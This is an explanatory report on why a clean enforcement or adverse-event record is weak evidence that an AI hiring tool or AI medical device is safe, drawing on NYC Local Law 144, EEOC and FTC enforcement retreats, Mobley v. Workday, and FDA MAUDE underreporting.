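The same agency can be likely to detect violations of one law and very unlikely to detect violations of another. A barista knows when a manager changes a shift without notice and can report it, but a job applicant doesn't know what score the hiring software gave. These successes, including the $38.9 million the agency took from Starbucks, could therefore mislead someone judging an employer's record under Local Law 144 into thinking the agency would have caught a biased hiring tool.

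Sources disagree about whether the law lets the DCWP look for violations without waiting for a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that it gives the agency no proactive powers of investigation or discovery. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely uses it.

The two statements may concern different things. The agency read 32 audits online, which required no special powers. It would need such powers to make an employer reveal how much weight it gives to a software score, and without that information the agency often can't tell whether the law applies. However, the agency blamed a lack of resources when it defended its reliance on complaints, which suggests that it could have done more with a larger staff.

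### New leadership in 2026

The agency has since changed. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as its commissioner. In April, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, warned clients to reassess their compliance. In November, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, described a new Research and Analytics Division and a greater capacity for complex, data-driven investigations. The agency lacked those skills when it reviewed the 32 companies.

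The mayor's budget would also fund 181 new posts at the agency by the 2029 fiscal year, Levine told the Council in May (Levine (2026), in the second *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). The agency was then authorized to employ 561 people, up from 484 in March, but its staff had fallen from 425 to 409 over the same period. That left 152 vacant posts, which added nothing to its ability to detect violations.

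Hiring tools have not been a top priority. Gibson Dunn's account of the new priorities in April covers hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and delivery workers' pay, but not Local Law 144. By autumn there were signs of more interest. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws, and WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

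No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Levine's two budget testimonies name the agency's recent cases, including ones involving delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a storage company, a solar firm and a used-car dealer, but none under this law. The Comptroller's auditors had found that enforcement actions were rare in the first two years and that the agency had not followed up to make sure employers corrected the problems.

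An employer's clean record is slightly stronger evidence after the first year of much tougher enforcement, but only if the agency has begun to examine hiring tools. An aggressive agency that is busy with junk fees is no more likely to find a biased hiring tool than a timid one. From 2023 to 2025, operators misrouted most test calls and reviewers missed most of the potential problems in the material they reviewed. New staff in 2027 cannot make an employer's lack of complaints or penalties in those years better evidence unless they go back and examine what the employer did.

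## US federal agencies that stopped enforcing: discrimination and consumer protection

While New York City was promising tougher enforcement, federal agencies were enforcing less. The EEOC stopped acting on the kind of discrimination that hiring software is most likely to cause, and the FTC set aside an order it had obtained against an AI writing service.

These reversals amount to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves the others alone. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an order that made federal action against biased software far less likely. Hiring software ranked applicants in much the same way the day after the order as it had the day before. If federal cases then become rarer, better software can't explain the drop, at least at first.

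### Discrimination without intent

US law recognises two kinds of workplace discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when a manager turns down an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business justification. The law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281* gives the example of requiring a high school diploma, which can rule out more people in some groups than in others. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Congress amended Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in 1991 to cover them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

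Most algorithmic bias is of this second kind. Developers rarely instruct a model to reject Black or older applicants, but a model trained on a company's past hires can learn to favour traits those people shared, such as attending certain colleges or having no career gaps. A rejected applicant has to show that somebody meant to discriminate to prove disparate treatment, and perhaps nobody did. A disparate-impact claim can instead start from pass rates by group, like those in New York's bias audits.

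### What the agencies stopped doing

Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025, aiming to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and directs the administration to review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on the theory.

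The EEOC followed with an internal memo on 15 September. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), staff had until the end of that month to close all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions. They were to send the workers "right to sue" letters by 31 October, giving each worker 90 days to file a federal lawsuit. 2LT International News' *Critics warn EEOC retreat weakens protections against algorithmic bias* (2025) noted that workers who sued would have neither the EEOC's resources nor its subpoena power.

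The agency also lost much of its ability to find this kind of bias. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, reports that the EEOC cut the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, whose work is critical in cases about unintentional discrimination by AI. Rebuilding that staff would take a future EEOC much longer than reversing the memo.

On 4 June 2026 the EEOC (2026) announced a new National Enforcement Plan. According to Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026) of the law firm Seyfarth, the agency will not start or continue any disparate-impact litigation under the plan and will avoid the theory in investigations as far as possible. The new plan does not mention AI, although AI in hiring was a top concern in the previous one. No other federal agency can take over this work, because only the EEOC has authority to investigate private employers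 for job discrimination.

Five days later the Justice Department published an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The opinion concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. According to the lawyers de Kervor and Levine, a second opinion, on 12 June, concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The second opinion matters for software that scores loan applicants.

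Neither Congress nor the courts have abolished disparate impact under Title VII. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring such claims. An employer with a biased tool may therefore be breaking the same law it would have broken in 2024, with no federal agency willing to enforce it.

### Sixty cases or four

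Suppose that 1,000 hiring tools are in use and 200 of them are unlawfully biased. The probability of detecting a biased tool falls from 0.3 to 0.02 after the policy change, and no fair tool faces an enforcement action. These figures are invented, and 0.3 is probably too high, since applicants seldom know that software has scored them.

| | Before (0.3) | After (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased tools that draw a visible action | 60 | 4 |
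| Biased tools with a clean record | 140 | 196 |
| Fair tools with a clean record | 800 | 800 |
| Chance that a tool with a clean record is biased | 14.9% | 19.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean record | 1.43 | 1.02 |

Someone who counted cases would see a 93% fall and might conclude that discrimination had nearly disappeared, although all 200 biased tools are still in use. For a buyer who knows only that a fifth of all tools are biased, a clean record used to lower the chance that a tool was biased from 20% to 14.9%. After the change, it lowers that chance only to 19.7%, so the buyer learns almost nothing by checking.

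The EEOC's decision also made clean records from before 2025 weaker evidence of safety. A charge can take years to produce anything public, and the agency closed charges that were still pending. If applicants had complained in 2024 about a tool they encountered in 2023, the EEOC might have sued in 2026. Now it won't, and the tool's record for 2023 will stay clean unless the applicants themselves sue.

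Detection could fall further if employers stop filing annual EEO-1 reports on the make-up of their workforce. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to advance a proposed rule that would end these reports, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *EEOC’s 2026 National Enforcement Plan and Related Actions* (2026). The reports are a poor test of a hiring tool because they count employees and leave out rejected applicants, but an unusual workforce can be a reason to look at how a company hires.

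Employers themselves may stop testing their hiring methods for unintentional bias. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the June opinion complicates their decisions about whether to continue. The natural experiment starts to break down at this point, because employers who no longer expect an investigation may buy worse tools or leave faults unrepaired. The 200 biased tools could become 250. A buyer in 2027 would then have reason to be less confident in a tool, both because a clean record would be weaker evidence and because more of the tools on the market would be biased.

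The probability of detection has not fallen for every kind of violation. Brooks and colleagues expect the EEOC to pursue intentional discrimination, including racial quotas and hiring goals that work like quotas. An employer's clean record may now be stronger evidence that it has no such quota, while providing almost no evidence about its software.

### The case for dropping weak cases

The agencies can argue in their defence that some of the earlier enforcement was mistaken. If so, dropping it removes false alarms, which makes the regulator more informative.

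The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, and so pressured them to hire by race to keep their numbers even. Unequal pass rates do not prove that a test is unfair. If one group of applicants has less relevant experience, a good test of experience will pass fewer of them. In its opinion, quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the department says disparate impact should serve only to "smoke out intentional discrimination".

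Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, and that the department relied on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also object to the department's view that hiring tests are presumptively related to the job, which they think would encourage employers to use unvalidated AI tools. Courts will have to settle the constitutional question. A ruling for the department would change which tools are unlawful, but it would not stop a tool from unfairly screening out older applicants.

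The Rytr case is a better example of a possible false alarm. Rytr sold AI writing tools, including one for testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC announced actions against Rytr and four other companies in a sweep it called Operation AI Comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The FTC, then chaired by Lina Khan, concluded that the review tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post large numbers of fake reviews, Broadband Breakfast reported. Rytr settled, and the consent order banned it from offering AI-generated reviews.

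On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. It now found that the facts alleged in the complaint did not violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. It added that the order brought consumers no benefit and unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The law blog Inside Privacy calls this the FTC's first action to carry out the plan, which called for a review of all the agency's final orders.

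The FTC had looked at the same alleged facts twice and reached opposite conclusions. The second conclusion has some merit, since plenty of software can write a fake review, and a prediction about what subscribers will do is weaker evidence than a shopper whom a fake review actually deceived. However, only the finding about Section 5 bears on whether Rytr broke the law, because the FTC could have objected to a burden on innovation even if Rytr had. No opponent tested the new reasoning, because Rytr agreed to the decision. Two commissioners made it, at an agency that normally has five, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025).

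Dropping mistaken cases makes a clean record slightly more informative, but only if the agency keeps pursuing real violations. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of bad systems the agency acts against and *f* is the share of acceptable ones. Suppose *d* was 30% and *f* was 5%, which gives a ratio of 0.95/0.7, or 1.36. If the agency drops only its mistaken cases, *f* falls to zero and the ratio rises to 1.43. If it also drops nearly all its valid cases, *d* falls to 2% and the ratio falls to 1.02.

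The FTC examined the Rytr complaint and gave reasons why it failed. The EEOC, however, closed charges because of the legal theory behind them, regardless of how good the worker's evidence was. Even if most of those charges were weak, some probably involved real violations.

The FTC still intends to pursue AI fraud that causes tangible harm to consumers, according to GRC Report's *FTC Vacates Rytr AI Order, Signaling Shift Under Trump Administration’s AI Policy*. But people who buy a bad blender because of a fake review rarely learn that the review was fake, let alone which program wrote it. If the FTC waits for evidence of harm, the makers of such programs may never face enforcement, however their customers use the programs.

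### What a private lawsuit can reveal

Lawsuits can still expose a biased tool after an agency stops enforcing. The best-known example is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco against a company that sells software for managing staff and screening job applicants. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, describes the claims of Derek Mobley and other plaintiffs against Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that every one rejected him, sometimes within hours. The plaintiffs allege that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, partly because Workday trains the tools on information about employers'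 existing staff. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject.

These experiences are weak evidence of bias by themselves. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, many people outside these groups will also have had long runs of rejections. A rejection within hours suggests that software made the decision, but the software may only have checked for a required licence.

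Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, so little of the suit would remain without the disparate-impact theory. The EEOC had supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the agency cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted. A similar plaintiff today could not expect the EEOC's support.

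In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age discrimination, which more than 15,000 other applicants over 40 have since joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims as a class action as well. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than five years after Mobley first took his complaint to the EEOC in June 2021. During that time, an employer using the software could truthfully have told applicants that no court had found it biased.

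The fact that 15,000 people joined the case doesn't show that Workday's AI was biased against each of them. Preliminary approval let Mobley notify people in a similar position before Workday could show that their situations differed. Workday now argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to the company's filings, the plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, most of the employers in the declarations were not using the features, and the applicants had no way of knowing.

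Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. That comparison reveals little, because people who got the job had no reason to join the lawsuit. A better test would compare rejection rates among all applicants in each age group, with the features on and with them off. If older applicants did equally badly either way, the software would probably not be to blame. Markedly worse results for them where the features were on would suggest that the software contributed, although employers that switch the features on may differ in other ways too.

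Discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's records, is one of the few ways for outsiders to get figures like these. But Workday says that the data produced so far contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Without knowing applicants' ages, nobody can use the tens of thousands of pages of records to compare age groups. The plaintiffs might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates on CVs, though with some errors.

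Workday could also win without anyone learning whether its tools are fair. It has argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have taken that position, according to HR Dive. If higher courts agree, the age claim could fail regardless of how the software treats older people. Lin could also refuse to certify a class because hundreds of employers configured the features differently. Each applicant would then have to sue alone, and few people will pay for a statistical expert to challenge a single job rejection.

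## Medical devices: how much harm goes unreported

No US federal law requires employers to report when a hiring tool treats someone unfairly, but manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports. A clean record should therefore be much better evidence of safety for a medical AI system than for a hiring tool.

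Some harms from medical devices are easier to notice than others. If a scanner burns a patient, the patient notices, and the hospital has to tell the manufacturer, which has to tell the FDA. But if a program that reads scans misses more tumours than it should, no patient or doctor sees anything unusual. Studies of doctors, nurses and manufacturers have found that even obvious failures often go unreported.

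### Who has to report

The duty to report covers adverse events, which are deaths, injuries or malfunctions associated with a device, whether or not the device caused them. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out different duties for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", meaning hospitals, nursing homes, and outpatient and surgical centres.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
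|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death or serious injury the device may have contributed to; malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days |
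| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions. Suppose a program fails to flag a brain haemorrhage on a scan, but the radiologist spots it and the patient recovers. The manufacturer may well have to report this if it finds out, since the same failure could kill the next patient. But the hospital has no duty to tell the manufacturer, so the FDA learns of the near miss only if somebody volunteers it. Doctors' offices do not count as user facilities, so hospitals' reporting duties do not apply to them.

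Every reporting deadline runs from the day the organisation learns of the event, so a manufacturer that hears nothing from its customers can comply fully without reporting anything. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Nearly all reports therefore come from the companies that a report could hurt most, much as the farmers in the foot-and-mouth example had to report themselves.

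Manufacturers must also keep a file of complaints and assess whether each one is reportable. The file contains much more than the FDA receives, and a hospital choosing between two products could ask for a summary. A company that has assessed 500 complaints and found none reportable has some evidence of safety, but an empty file could mean that the product is flawless, that it has no customers, or that its customers don't report problems.

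### What the public database holds

The reports go into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million device reports a year and has published them in MAUDE since 1999. The main file held about 23.6 million records by the end of 2025. A full record names the product and its manufacturer, classifies the event as a death, injury or malfunction, gives codes for what went wrong, and describes the event in a few lines. The FDA removes the names of the person who reported the event and the hospital where it happened.

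If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, MAUDE has four records of it, so the number of records can exceed the number of events. The database also doesn't include how often people used a device. The FDA's file of devices named in reports grew from about 863,000 entries for 2015 to 2.9 million for 2025. Nobody can tell from the database alone whether devices became more dangerous, people used them more, or people reported more of what went wrong.

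Some reports were never in MAUDE. From 1997 to 2019, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. The agency now publishes the spreadsheets it received between 1999 and April 2019 as separate files. A surgeon who looked up a device in MAUDE in 2015 could have found few reports and never known about the spreadsheets.

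### How many events go unreported

In 1986 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. It also found that the more serious a problem was, the less likely anyone was to report it. People still quote the 1% figure, but it predates 1990, when Congress first required hospitals to report device problems. The figure can't be treated as today's rate, but it is a reason to take a reporting rate of 0.01 seriously when correcting the rule of three for underreporting.

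Later figures are higher but still low. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* (Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that as few as 3% of adverse events may reach the FDA, and a government inspector's finding that hospital staff did not report 86% of events even to their own hospital's incident system. The 86% figure isn't specific to devices. If it holds for them, and if hospitals learn of events mainly through these systems, a hospital that passed on everything it knew would still report only about one event in seven to the FDA.

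Dhruva and colleagues surveyed 509 American internists, cardiologists and oncologists about what they would do if a patient had an adverse event probably related to a drug or device. The researchers expected doctors to overstate how likely they were to report, so they asked a random half of the sample about "the average physician in your specialty" and the rest about themselves. Two-thirds of the doctors asked about themselves said they were very or somewhat likely to report the event to the FDA. Of those asked about the average physician, 49% thought that physician was likely to report, and 9% thought it very likely. The most common reasons for not reporting were a lack of time and not knowing how. More than half of the doctors asked about themselves said a possible reason was not knowing that they should report.

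These answers concern intentions, and only 39% of the doctors invited took part. Doctors who care about reporting were probably more willing to answer the survey, so the true figures may be lower. The survey also asked about an event the doctor had already linked to a product, and making that link is often the hardest step with software that gives advice.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 surveys of doctors, nurses and other hospital staff. About 94% agreed that reporting adverse events makes patients safer. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one, and 42% did not know that their country had a programme for monitoring such events.

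The 17% is the share of people who have ever reported anything, not the share of events that get reported. Suppose 45 of 100 nurses have each seen ten device problems, and 17 of those 45 have each reported one. They have reported 17 of 450 problems, or about 4%. If each of the 45 had seen only one problem, the same survey answers would mean they had reported 38%. The pooled figures are consistent with both rates.

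Eighteen of the 19 studies come from India and the other from Saudi Arabia, and their results varied widely. American hospitals operate under different laws and have more experience with reporting, so the percentages can't be applied to the FDA's database. The American survey found similar obstacles, though, since many of its doctors also did not know how to report or that they should. Believing that reporting is important apparently does little to make people report.

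None of these studies gives a reporting rate for AI devices, but together they make it hard to defend the assumption that a hospital with a problem would have told someone.

### Late, undated and bundled reports

Even when a manufacturer does report, the public may have to wait. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured the gap between the day a manufacturer said it learned of an event and the day the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the press release for the study, gives the results for 4,432,548 reports received between September 2019 and December 2022:

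- 71% arrived within the 30 days allowed;
- 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days;
- 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days;
- 15.5% had a missing or invalid date, so nobody can tell whether they were late.

Among reports with usable dates, 16% (600,497) were late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. The press release's figure of "over 1.2 million" reports that missed the deadline also includes 685,094 undated reports, some of which may have been on time.

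Late reporting alone only slightly weakens a clean record as evidence of safety. Of the reports with usable dates, 89% had reached the FDA within six months of the manufacturer learning of the event. For someone who checks the database at that point, the delay multiplies the probability of detection by about 0.89, whereas a failure to report at all can multiply it by 0.1 or less. But the delays are very uneven. Three manufacturers and 13 devices account for more than half of the late reports, and manufacturers were late with 22.4% of reports on high-risk devices, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk ones. A recent clean record is therefore weakest as evidence for the devices most likely to hurt someone. The study covers only reports that eventually arrived, so it can't measure how many never did.

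Manufacturers can also hide events by bundling several into one report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in The BMJ. The FDA had ended alternative summary reporting in 2019 "in the spirit of public transparency", but the study found that the agency kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of these reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, the manufacturer wrongly described a bundle as a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

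Adding 12,000 missing events to more than two million reports a year would hardly change any national total. But it could greatly change the record of one product if its manufacturer bundled its reports. Because the exemptions were secret, a hospital comparing two devices could not know that one company was reporting each event separately while the other was sending summaries.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

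*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, a 2021 study, counted 215 adverse event reports from 2015 to 2019 for software that is itself a medical device rather than built into a machine. MAUDE received 5.1 million reports on all devices in those years, so such software accounted for about one in 24,000.

In the fullest study of AI devices, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports on devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023 and listed as using AI or machine learning. Their dataset has 823 devices and 943 reports, or slightly more than one report per device over as much as 14 years.

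The average doesn't show how unevenly the reports are spread. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by product type, in which the top four types account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. By either figure, a few products account for most of the reports, including a laboratory system that identifies bacteria and fungi, with 319, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, with 275.

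The researchers warn against concluding that these two products are bad. Nobody knows how often people used them compared with the others, and their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. If so, their long records would partly reflect careful reporting, and some of the other products' clean records would reflect poor reporting.

Many of the 943 reports also have little to do with AI. Several users of the glucose meter had made mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. Both deaths in the dataset involved people who used the meter, but neither person who reported a death indicated that the meter had caused it. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst. By contrast, a hospital monitoring platform had only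 two reports, both of it failing to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could easily kill someone.

Missing information makes it difficult to do more than count the reports. Reports on AI devices always omit where the event happened. 32% lack the date of the event and 73% lack whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 22% and 43% for devices in general. Some of these gaps may come from the form, because the location belongs to a section meant for hospitals and importers, while manufacturers file most of the reports. But the location is especially useful for AI, which can work well in the hospital where its developers tested it and badly in another.

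### Faults that no single case reveals

A better reporting form would still miss many of the problems specific to AI, because the FDA's system collects events that happen to individual patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80% when the patient turns out to be healthy. That is not necessarily a malfunction, since a fifth of such patients should be healthy. If the program gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but someone has to look at the results together to see it.

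Drift can also go unreported. A program's accuracy can decline after its release because patients, equipment or medical practice change while the program stays the same. Suppose a program used to catch 90 of every 100 cancers and now catches 80. Doctors already know that it misses some, so each of the ten extra misses looks like one of the ten they expected. No rule requires a hospital to report another miss by a tool known to be imperfect. To detect the decline, someone has to compare the program's results with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

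The FDA's categories also do not cover a program that works well on average but poorly for one group. Skin cancer software could mistake harmless moles for cancer more often in pale patients because it has learned to treat strong contrast with the surrounding skin as a sign of cancer. As with the biased hiring tool, only a comparison between groups reveals the pattern. Doctors who find a program useless may also stop looking at it, which protects their patients but gives nobody a reason to file a report.

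The best-known example of a fault found through testing is in a sepsis model from Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with electronic health records. The model was meant to warn staff which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it when Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021.

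The usual score for such a model is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

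Epic disputed the study's method and released a revised model in 2022, so these figures describe an old version at one hospital system. They also measure errors rather than injuries, because doctors recognised many of the missed cases themselves. Epic had sold the model without FDA clearance, so the case doesn't show a failure of the FDA's reporting system. It does show how a model that misses two patients in three can go unnoticed. A missed patient produces no alert, and staff who are treating sepsis have little reason to check whether a program should have warned them an hour earlier. The researchers found the misses by comparing the model's scores with patients' records, without relying on complaints.

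### Why AI devices have fewer reports and recalls

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. By November 2024, the FDA's adverse event database, MAUDE, had reports for 36 of them, or 5.2%. Manufacturers had recalled 40, or 5.8%, most often because of software faults such as wrong doses or scans attached to the wrong patient. A recall can mean a repair or a software update as well as a withdrawal. Both rates are lower than earlier studies found for devices without AI.

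AI devices may really be safer. About three-quarters of the 691 belong to radiology, where software typically marks up an image for a specialist who also looks at it. Such software can't puncture an artery or leave metal fragments in a hip. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to other devices, because the earlier studies that Lin and colleagues cite include surgical and implanted devices. A fairer test would compare AI with conventional software that does the same job. All stand-alone software together had 215 reports in five years, so few reports may be normal for software, with or without AI.

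Many AI devices are also new, and some may have few users. Of the devices cleared since 2021, 2.0% had an adverse event report, compared with 7.1% of the older ones. This difference could arise because reports build up with use, but it could also reflect a real improvement in quality. Lin and colleagues had no usage figures to distinguish between the two explanations.

Some low report counts may result from how the study counted devices. A product can receive several clearances as its manufacturer updates it, and the study treated each clearance as a separate device. When a report is filed under one clearance number, the others can still show no reports, even though they cover essentially the same product.

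The remaining possibility is that harm occurs and nobody reports it. We can use the recalls to measure this roughly. A recalled device had a fault that the manufacturer or the FDA thought worth correcting, so we can check how often MAUDE contained any reports of a problem before the recall.

| | Adverse event report | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 22 | 629 | 651 |

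Of the 40 recalled devices, 26 had no adverse event report. If we treat recalled devices as faulty and the rest as acceptable, the detection probability was 14/40, or 35%, and the chance that an acceptable device had a report was 22/651, or 3.4%. The likelihood ratio in favor of a device being acceptable, given no reports in MAUDE, is then 0.966/0.65, or about 1.5. Having no reports raises the probability that a device is acceptable from 94.2%, the share of these devices that were not recalled, to 96.0%.

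This calculation, which Lin and colleagues did not make, is crude. Some recalls concern trivial faults that would never hurt anyone, and some reports are missing because the manufacturer fixed the fault early. Both would make 35% too low as an estimate of how often real harm comes to light. But reports sometimes trigger recalls, and the 651 devices in the bottom row include any with faults that nobody ever found, both of which would make the estimate too high. Still, 26 of 40 known faults were missing from the database, so it is a poor basis for ruling out unknown ones.

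The absence of a recall mostly means that the manufacturer has not decided to recall the product, and it is not an official finding of safety either. CEPR, a think tank critical of the device industry, citing a December 2025 Government Accountability Office report, points out that companies start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA has ordered only four since Congress gave it the power in 1990.

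Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises companies on getting medical software to market, counted 244 stand-alone AI devices with no adverse event reports or recalls. This could be because the devices are safe, because hardly anyone uses them, or because users don't report what goes wrong.

No widely used diagnostic tool is free of errors, so an empty record of reported harm can't mean that one is safe in that sense. Suppose a program detects 95% of fractures, which would be very good, and hospitals run it on 20,000 patients who have one. It misses 1,000 fractures. Radiologists may catch nearly all of those, in which case patients come to little harm and the device is acceptable. Or the radiologists may have come to rely on the program and miss the same fractures. An empty record doesn't show which of these happened, but a study comparing the radiologists' final readings with later diagnoses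 would.

The second explanation, low use, is probably true of some of the 244, since clearance only gives a company permission to sell, and a device that no hospital has bought will have a clean record. Manufacturers could show which devices are little used by publishing how many patients each has assessed. If a device had assessed two million patients, low use would no longer explain its clean record, and the remaining explanations would be that it is safe or that harm went unreported.

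The third explanation has the most direct evidence, including the surveys of health workers and the 26 recalled devices without a report. It does not require concealment. A radiologist who overrules a mistaken program has done the job properly, has no legal duty to report anything, and has another scan waiting. All three explanations can also be true at once, of different devices or even of the same one, so the 244 clean records cannot each be counted as evidence of safety.

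Device makers argue that the existing controls have proved effective and that AI does not need a separate regime. Those controls require a company to satisfy the FDA before it sells a device, and afterwards to investigate complaints, report serious events and correct faults. The argument has some support, because manufacturers found and fixed faults in at least some of those 26 devices before anyone had filed a report, as a good quality system should. Low report counts are much weaker support, because they depend on the same controls whose effectiveness is in question. If the controls failed to detect missed diagnoses or drift, the counts would also be low.

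The FDA's initial review can't make up for missing reports of harm by itself. Lin and colleagues found that the public summaries of these reviews included a safety assessment for only 28% of the devices and a bias assessment for 9%. Six devices had data from a randomised trial. The companies may have given the FDA more than the summaries contain, but a hospital that relies on public documents often has little pre-sale evidence to combine with a clean record after the sale.

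### TruDi: when reports increase

The opposite mistake is to treat a large number of reports as proof of danger. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery, which takes place close to the eyes, the brain and major arteries. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between the change and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including at least ten injuries. In some of these cases, the system allegedly misled surgeons about the position of their instruments.

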